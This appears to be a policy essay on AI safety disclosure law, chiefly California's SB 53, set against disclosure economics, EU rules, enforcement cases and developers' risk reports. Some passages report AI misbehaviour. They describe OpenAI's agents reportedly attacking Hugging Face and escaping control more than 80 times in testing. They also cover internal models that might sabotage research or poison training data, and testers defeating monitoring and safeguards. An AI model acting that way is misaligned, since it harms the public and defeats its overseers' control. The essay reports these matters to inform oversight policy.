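Unravelling requires claims that outsiders can verify. A laboratory can measure the fat in a salad dressing, but it is harder to verify whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, because the answer depends on who tries, for how long, with which safeguards in place, and how skilled they are at getting around them. A developer with a score of 10 can publish the same reassuring claim as one with a score of 90, so the claim gives customers no reason to pay the safer developer more, and that developer gains little by making it.

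Outsiders also may not know whether a result exists. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985 for managers whose investors can't tell whether they have any news. Suppose that half of AI developers have run a safety test, that the five scores are equally common, and that a developer that hasn't tested can't prove it. Among 1,000 developers, 500 have no result, and their models would score 50 on average. If the 100 developers with a score of 10 and the 100 with a score of 30 stay silent, outsiders can't distinguish them from those 500. Customers who understand this will expect a silent developer's model to score about 41. A developer with a score of 30 therefore does better by staying silent, but one with a score of 50 still discloses.

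If 95% of developers have run the test, a developer that withholds its score is much less likely to be mistaken for an untested one. Customers then expect a score of only about 18 from a silent developer, and every developer with a score of 30 or more discloses it. Customers' knowledge that a company ran a test is therefore enough to put pressure on it to publish the result.

These models assume that readers are suspicious of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested that assumption in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The first players mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and the second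 players guessed too high when they were told nothing. Their guesses improved when they repeatedly learned the true number afterward. Readers of AI safety documents rarely get that feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out.

Disclosure can also be expensive, because it can reveal methods to competitors or weaknesses to attackers. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a modest cost stops the unravelling partway. In the example, if publishing a score costs $25 million, only the developers with scores of 90 and 70 publish.

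Perhaps the largest difference from groceries is that a customer who buys access to an AI model would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. Most customers will pay for a model that writes good code, but few will pay much extra to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people. A developer may therefore have little to gain from proving that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

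Developers still have other reasons to disclose, including reputation, recruitment and relations with government. They may also want a law that binds their rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger version of SB 53, after lobbying against the original the year before. An expert told the magazine that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder competitors. OpenAI may have both motives. A new reporting duty burdens a company that already has a large compliance staff less than a rival that would have to hire one.

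### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring developers to disclose what they know can backfire, because a company can comply by not investigating the risks. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

Suppose customers would pay 100 for a safe model and 40 for a risky one. A model is equally likely to be either, and a test that costs 1 would show which it is. With no duty to disclose, sceptical customers assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad result, so they pay it only 40. A developer that tests gets 100 half the time and 40 half the time, an average of 70, or 69 after paying for the test. It would get only 40 without testing, so it tests.

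Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose every result they have, and they obey. Silence then shows that a developer has no result, so customers pay it the average price of 70. That is more than the 69 it would get by testing, so it skips the test and customers learn nothing.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have, while voluntary disclosure may lead them to gather more. They found that the choice between the rules does not matter if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, since it gains nothing from its customers' ignorance. Frontier developers would do some testing under any rule, because they need to know what their products can do. The incentive to gather more information matters most for expensive searches for dangerous abilities that no customer has asked about.

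A developer that has to test its model cannot choose to stay ignorant of the model's risks. The EU's AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. California requires testing indirectly, by making large developers publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it. Neither rule guarantees a good test. A developer that fears what a test might find can choose one that catches only half of the real cases and truthfully report that it found nothing.

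### What liability adds

A September 2026 CNA explainer notes that no broad US rule makes AI developers disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But without a specific law, a privately held company that finds something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there has been no data breach and no customer has been injured.

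SB 53 changes this by making some disclosures compulsory and by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban on false statements partly makes up for the difficulty of verification. If developers expect to be penalized for lying, their reassurances are some evidence of safety even when readers can't check them. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes but also gives companies a way to contest enforcement.

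California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. To see how strongly such fines deter, suppose a developer has a bad result that it must publish, and that publishing it would cost $20 million in delayed sales. If it leaves the result out, there is a 10% chance that the state will discover the omission and prove it in court. The expected cost of hiding the result is:

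expected cost = probability of being caught × total cost if caught

| Assumptions | Chance of being caught | Cost if caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine, one violation | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| The same fine, where insiders often report | 50% | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Illinois's maximum fine, repeat violation | 10% | $3 million | $0.3 million |
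| EU's maximum fine, company with $20 billion in revenue | 10% | $600 million | $60 million |
| California's fine plus $300 million in lawsuits and lost contracts | 10% | $301 million | $30.1 million |

With these numbers, neither state's fine comes close to outweighing the $20 million gained by hiding the result, and neither would be enough even if detection were certain. California's fine would outweigh the gain only if a court counted at least 200 violations, perhaps by treating each day as a separate violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. That maximum is enough in this example, but regulators rarely impose it.

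The last row probably describes the more important deterrent in America. A company caught breaking a disclosure law also risks lawsuits, lost customers and closer attention from every other regulator. These consequences are more severe when people care about the violation, so they will deter least when the omission looks like a technicality.

### Employees who report what the company leaves out

Insiders make detection more likely. They can also answer the central question in Dye's model, which is whether a company has information to disclose, because an engineer knows whether her company ran a test.

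Before SB 53, speaking out could put an employee's finances at risk. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements that had threatened their vested shares if they criticised the company. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

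SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a hidden result must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. This limits what the public learns, but it also lets the state investigate a dangerous weakness before attackers read about it.

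New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. This matters more than it would in most laws, because the expected fine depends heavily on the chance of detection, and outsiders have few ways to detect violations.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own safety framework required special safeguards against deception and research sabotage by models with high cyber risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards, which would violate SB 53.

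OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had found no such autonomy through its tests and internal experts, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

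The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The accusation remains unproven. OpenAI's reading may be right, but it would be more convincing if the company had clarified the rule before a model triggered it. The law did give outsiders a specific commitment to enforce, since anyone could compare the published framework with the published report. But the outcome depended on how autonomous the model was, and the public had mainly OpenAI's word for that. The dispute also gives every developer a reason to make its next framework vaguer, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague commitment.

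### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone much further in response to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

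California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI six weeks later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and then "thwarted" the investigation. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

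These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

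If the figure of 80 is accurate, the state learned it through a legal demand, after the company had spent months publishing its own accounts. The alleged stonewalling suggests that such demands work slowly. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff testify.

The state's suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, both far older than SB 53. Unfair competition carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a company misleads the public. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. Because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over a breach of almost any other law, the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53. As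 of early December 2026, neither the Codex dispute nor this suit had led to a penalty under SB 53.

Other officials have also used general powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, partly under a deceptive-practices law that allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes an industry-wide FTC probe and a request for information from attorneys general in 15 states. Such inquiries can uncover facts that SB 53 does not require developers to disclose, but they usually begin after something has publicly gone wrong.

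Enforcing SB 53 will take people who can tell whether a developer's safety claims make sense. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### The constitutional limit

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Companies have this protection too, so a developer can challenge a disclosure law as "compelled speech". Lawfare explains that the result can depend on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the court demands.

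The easiest test for a government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require the disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a commercial service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Compelled speech outside commerce usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

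A disclosure requirement can lose *Zauderer*'s protection if its subject is controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a Californian law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state services, including abortion. IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'* reports that a journalist later spent more than a year working out from contracts and tax filings how such centres in Florida operated.

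A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these reports went beyond commercial facts because they made companies express views on contested political questions. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the provisions probably failed it. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

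The same court reached a similar result weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The law at issue required online services to write reports on the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content, and to give the reports to the state on request. Although the reports weren't meant for publication, the court held that the state was probably forcing companies to voice opinions about lawful content.

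### xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026, including where the data came from, whether it is copyrighted and when they collected it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI argues the law compels speech and violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets.

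A federal district court refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge reasoned that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives customers facts they can use to choose between models. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the strict scrutiny xAI wanted. PPC Land reports that the trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its secrets too generally to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field.

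xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to their votes, and the appeal is still pending. Even if xAI loses it, the lower court will still have to decide the case in full.

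The court's reasoning may matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually litigates against government restrictions on speech, sided with California, arguing in its brief that governments need substantial room to require accurate information about commercial products.

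### Which frontier AI duties are most exposed

The safest duties in SB 53 require developers to state plain facts about a product on sale, such as its release date, its intended uses and whether outside evaluators tested it. Reports to officials about past incidents also look fairly safe, since they mostly record what occurred and governments have long required them from other industries. Whistleblower protection hardly raises the problem, because it stops companies from punishing speech and doesn't make them say anything.

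The ban on misleading statements should survive a constitutional challenge when it applies to claims made to customers, because the First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive commercial speech. A challenge is more likely to succeed if a state uses the ban against a chief executive's essay on the future of AI, which a court could treat as part of a public debate.

Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are probably the most exposed to legal challenge. A developer could argue that such an assessment is an opinion about the future, on which informed people's estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, and that *NetChoice* protects it from having to give one. California has good replies. SB 53 concerns deaths and physical damage rather than lawful expression, and developers choose their own methods and words. A summary of a completed assessment is also partly a factual account of what the company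 did.

Those replies are weaker for models that a developer uses only internally. The judge in xAI's case relied on the needs of customers choosing between products, but an internal model has no customers. California receives these assessments confidentially, which should reduce the burden on the company, although the court in *NetChoice* ruled against a reporting requirement even though the reports were confidential.

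The Ninth Circuit's decision will bind federal courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, where other appeals courts could reach the opposite conclusion about nearly identical duties.

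## Safety frameworks and risk reports

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, tests its models against thresholds it chooses, and publishes a summary of the results. California can penalise a developer that skips a step or breaks its own rules, but the developer decides most of what each step involves.

### From framework to model report

The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover. The developer must describe, for example, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, and how it manages risks from using models inside the company. The law sets no thresholds itself. A legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to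 explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

The developer also chooses the tests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped requirements to disclose testing when they narrowed the earlier proposal. The framework must explain how the developer reviews test results before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define "extensively". The developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, as long as it follows its own framework.

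Every frontier developer must publish a model report by the day of release, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the system card they would have published anyway.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Before then, it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do alone from its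 recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anyone can compare the versions and judge this argument, but California had no power to veto the change.

It can also be hard to tell which promises are legally enforceable. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. Its transparency hub lists a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside the policy. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow the framework it requires, so if a promise appears only in a voluntary policy, California may have to rely on the ban on misleading statements instead.

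The EU's Code of Practice asks developers for more detail, but most of it goes only to officials. Developers that sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

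| Step | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Developer chooses and publishes them | Developer chooses them and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Test the model | Developer chooses the tests | Developer chooses the tests, but often needs state-of-the-art methods |
| Decide on release | Developer follows its own framework | Developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion |
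| Report results | Public summary | Detailed results for the AI Office, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs |
| Report internal use | Confidential summary for the state, normally every three months | Description in the model report of how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or test other models |
| Update the report | When the developer releases a substantially modified version | When the case for safety weakens, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

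The samples let European officials see how a model behaved and judge whether the developer scored it fairly. A reader of a Californian summary may see only the score, or only the developer's conclusion.

### From threshold to conclusion: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026, is an example of how a developer gets from a threshold to a conclusion. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, one of the thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned response includes filters that block dangerous requests, staff who try to get past the filters, rewards for outsiders who succeed, and protection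 against theft of the model.

*Section 2*, an independent summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model could give "specific, actionable information" useful even to experts, and that it had probably crossed the known-weapons threshold. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns what a model can do, while the overall risk also depends on safeguards. But the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests, so those tests could no longer measure how much more it could do, and Anthropic had to rely on judgement.

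| Claim or fact | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a threshold for known weapons and plans safeguards above it | Yes, by reading the policy and comparing versions |
| The safeguards block dangerous requests | Partly, by trying to get past them, if the outsider has access to the model |
| The model probably crossed the threshold | No. Anthropic designed and interpreted the tests |
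| Catastrophic risks remain low | No. A reader can follow the reasoning but can't see all the evidence |
| A test result, fixed in advance, that would count as crossing the threshold | Missing |

Anthropic does not specify in advance exactly which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it says AI is changing too quickly. It may well be right, since a test written a year ago may be too easy for this year's models. But leaving them unspecified also lets a developer decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results. A developer could limit that freedom by writing down its criteria shortly before each round of testing and publishing them afterwards.

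Developers sometimes mention a test without giving the result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found several such cases in Anthropic's 150-page report on that model and complained of many in Google's much shorter report on Gemini 3 Pro.

Even when outsiders can test a model, they may be testing its safeguards more than its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A member of the public who tests Fable learns whether those safeguards work, but little about what the model could do without them.

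### Why "high risk" labels may not be comparable

Two developers can test the same model, get the same results and label it differently. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" for AI self-improvement if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research only if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that was only an excellent assistant would be "High" at OpenAI but below the threshold at Anthropic.

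In some cases, Anthropic's framework is more cautious than OpenAI's. Reaching OpenAI's top level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models developed in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If automation tripled the pace of progress without producing such an agent, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not reach "Critical".

Anthropic uses "doubled" to mean that developers would make two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so Anthropic would count progress as doubled at 81-fold a year, not 18-fold. A reader who assumed 18-fold would think the threshold much easier to reach than it is.

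The labels can also describe different things. OpenAI's "High" refers to a model's capability, while the "low" in Anthropic's risk reports refers to the danger that remains after safeguards, so both labels could be accurate for the same model. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use national and international standards, so regulators could eventually make the labels more comparable by agreeing on standard thresholds. According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. For now, a reader comparing two models has to ignore the labels and look for tests that both developers ran under similar conditions.

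### The confidential channel for internal use

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a model report when it makes a model available to other people, though giving outside evaluators access doesn't trigger this duty. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and explains to the office in writing.

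Developers send these summaries through a secure portal, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries under the state's public records law. New York's RAISE Act will require similar confidential summaries.

The bill would originally have required developers to publish their internal risk assessments, but legislators removed that requirement in early September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told colleagues at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) that developers would instead send the assessments to the state confidentially. Three business groups still objected that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal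 them from Cal OES. The worry about theft is reasonable, because the office will hold sensitive material from every large developer in one place.

The law doesn't specify what Cal OES should do with the internal-use summaries. It requires the office to review developers' incident reports, allows it to pass them to legislators and other agencies, and requires an annual account of them from 2027, but none of these provisions mentions the summaries. The office can read the summaries and look for problems, but it could also file them away without breaking the law. Its capacity may also limit what it can do. The Assembly's analysis estimated that the office's work under the bill might cost a few million dollars a year, depending on how many staff it needed.

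Each published framework must explain how the developer plans to manage internal risk, but the public doesn't learn what the developer found when it followed the plan. The annual account will contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents, so a reader may be unable to connect any of it to a particular model or company.

### What a fuller report on internal models would contain

The law also doesn't define what a summary must include, so a vague one could satisfy it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap. It focuses on models that do "privileged tasks" such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. This includes models that the company also sells, because they can still do sensitive work inside the company that outsiders don't see.

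Charnock and colleagues worry mainly that an internal model could damage the systems that produce its successors. A compromised or misaligned model might insert vulnerabilities into code, distort safety research or poison the data used to train the next model. They therefore want developers to report how long their models work without human guidance, as well as how capable the models are. A mistake could spread much further if a model runs unsupervised for days than if a person checks it every few minutes.

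Their full list covers models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Recognising that companies may not disclose everything, they identify four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in the most relevant areas
- what safeguards the company applies to its internal models
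- what proportion of changes to the systems that train frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item would give readers a proportion they could track. If it fell from 90% to 30% over a year, they would know that the company was relying much more on AI to check AI. They would still need to know how the company counted changes, because reviewing a thousand trivial edits is less useful than reviewing one change to the training objective.

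The paper recommends publishing a general report and giving regulators or trusted evaluators a more detailed confidential one. It gives examples of what experts can do with confidential access. David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. These cases support sharing details with people who can test them, but don't show that publishing the details would have helped.

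Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that written reports are hard to verify, but they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their published frameworks leave a record that others can use against them. That seems optimistic, because the record deters a developer only if somebody later finds out what happened, and outsiders have the least access to internal models. They also don't estimate the cost of their proposals, although they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models.

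### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Some information is dangerous to publish. If a developer explained exactly how its filters detect requests for help with a pathogen, attackers could use the explanation to design requests that get through. Disclosing commercial details can carry less obvious risks. If a company revealed that it had moved most of its computing power to internal research, competitors might move theirs too, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this could intensify the race between them. Rounding figures or delaying publication briefly would reduce these risks, and the public would still know roughly what was happening.

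Other facts are mostly just embarrassing for the company to disclose. If a company admits that nobody reviews most of the code its AI writes, the public learns a lot, though attackers may also learn a little. Charnock and colleagues accept that even with confidential reporting, regulators may find a company's practices inadequate. Identifying inadequate practices is one of the main reasons for having the reports.

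SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. It doesn't need approval before redacting, but the attorney general might later obtain the original.

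The business groups objected to this rule too, arguing that developers should not have to disclose confidential information in the first place. But when a company redacts something, readers can at least see that it is missing. Anthropic's first Risk Report, a voluntary document from February 2026, lists a redacted appendix in its contents, so readers can ask about material they would have had no reason to ask about if the company had silently left it out.

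The law keeps the summaries of internal use entirely confidential, without applying this line-by-line test. Legislators justified this by finding that the summaries may contain information that could threaten public safety. Some probably do, but so would many public model reports if developers did not redact them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could base their public reports on the confidential summaries, with the sensitive parts removed. California could require this and still protect the most sensitive details.

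The best argument for confidentiality is that it may make companies more candid. Polinsky and Shavell showed that a duty to publish can discourage testing. A developer that reports privately can also be frank about risks without giving competitors material for their marketing. But confidential reporting works only if the people who receive the reports can understand them and act on them. If Cal OES lacks the staff to do so, the public gives up the chance to scrutinize the reports and gets little in return.

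Companies can also be candid in public. In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He adds that his favourable view assumes the company did not leave out the worst of it. A company that admits an eleven-month failure is more believable when it reports good news, but readers still cannot check whether it has left out something worse.

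### Reporting at release or at fixed intervals

Laws often tie reporting to a model's release because companies already test their models and write system cards at that point. But that is also when companies are in the greatest hurry. If a company can't release a finished model until the risk assessment is done, managers will press the safety team to finish quickly, and the quality of the assessment may suffer.

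Some assessments already take longer than the release schedule allows. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the company was correcting the card by 6 February but did not publish its separate report on the model's sabotage risk until 10 February. The delay was minor and may have had other causes, but it suggests that a strict release-day deadline could sometimes produce a worse document than a deadline a month later.

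Release-day reports also come too late for dangers that arise earlier. Before any customer uses a model, it can sabotage research inside the company or be stolen. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before this use, but SB 53 did not require the company to publish anything at that stage. Tying reporting duties to release may encourage a developer to keep its strongest model private for longer, since that postpones the reports.

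A law could instead require a public report before a company first uses a model internally. This timing would match the danger better, but it could make the rush worse, and companies would strongly resist announcing models they might not release for months. It may also be unclear when internal use begins, because developers keep training models while their staff use them.

Reporting at fixed intervals avoids much of this. Suppose a developer is equally likely to start using a new model internally on any day between two reports, and each report covers every model in use on the day it appears. The table shows how long outsiders would wait to learn about the model.

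| Internal use before release | Report at release | Report every 90 days, average wait | Both, average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 days | 45 days | 18 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 45 days | 40 days |
| 200 days | 200 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Never released | No report | 45 days | 45 days |

Release-based and quarterly reports work best together, because release-based reports are faster for models that reach the market quickly and quarterly reports are faster for models that stay inside the company. Reporting every six months instead of every quarter would double the average wait for an unreleased model to about 91 days.

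Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer significantly changes how it uses its internal models. Reporting sooner could almost eliminate the wait for a report on an important new model, but only if the developer recognises the change as significant. They discuss a proposal to define a significant change as one that invalidates the developer's published argument for the model's safety. A developer whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous report, which would save work and make changes easier for readers to find.

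Anthropic already combines the two kinds of report. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company plans to publish Risk Reports two to four times a year. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models, not just a new one as a system card does. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic must explain how it affects the previous Risk Report. The August report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. Anthropic also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external reviews of the reports.

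Between Risk Reports, Anthropic may rely on comparisons with earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported that Opus 5 showed no new worrying alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Such comparisons save time when the models are similar, but an error in the first assessment can carry over to the second.

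Three weeks later, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Risk Report covers more models and uses than the system card, so the two don't contradict each other. But someone who had read only the card would have been more reassured than the company's wider assessment justified.

The August report also kept the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence than before, according to the commentary on it, because models had reached the top scores on Anthropic's best task-based tests. If AI begins to speed up AI research, developers could build much stronger models between one report and the next. Safeguards designed for the models in the last report would then need a larger safety margin, or developers would have to publish reports more often.

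### How complete the disclosures are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from academic researchers, tries to measure disclosure across companies. It scores them on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether they disclose particular facts, such as where their training data came from, how they tested a model and how people use the model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

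The score fell partly because the researchers made the questions harder and added companies that had published little. The score also gives each question equal weight, so a company can gain as much for disclosing a routine fact as for disclosing how it tests for catastrophic risks. It measures whether a company disclosed information, not whether its safety practices are good, so a developer could earn a point by clearly describing a poor test.

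The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The experts consider public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and grade areas including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the Winter 2025 edition, no company did better than a C+. The grades cover safety practices as well as disclosure, so a low one may mean that a company is careless, secretive or both. Another panel might weigh the same evidence differently.

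Both editions appeared in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has improved disclosure. They do provide a baseline, especially for companies that used to publish little, where the law should make the most difference.

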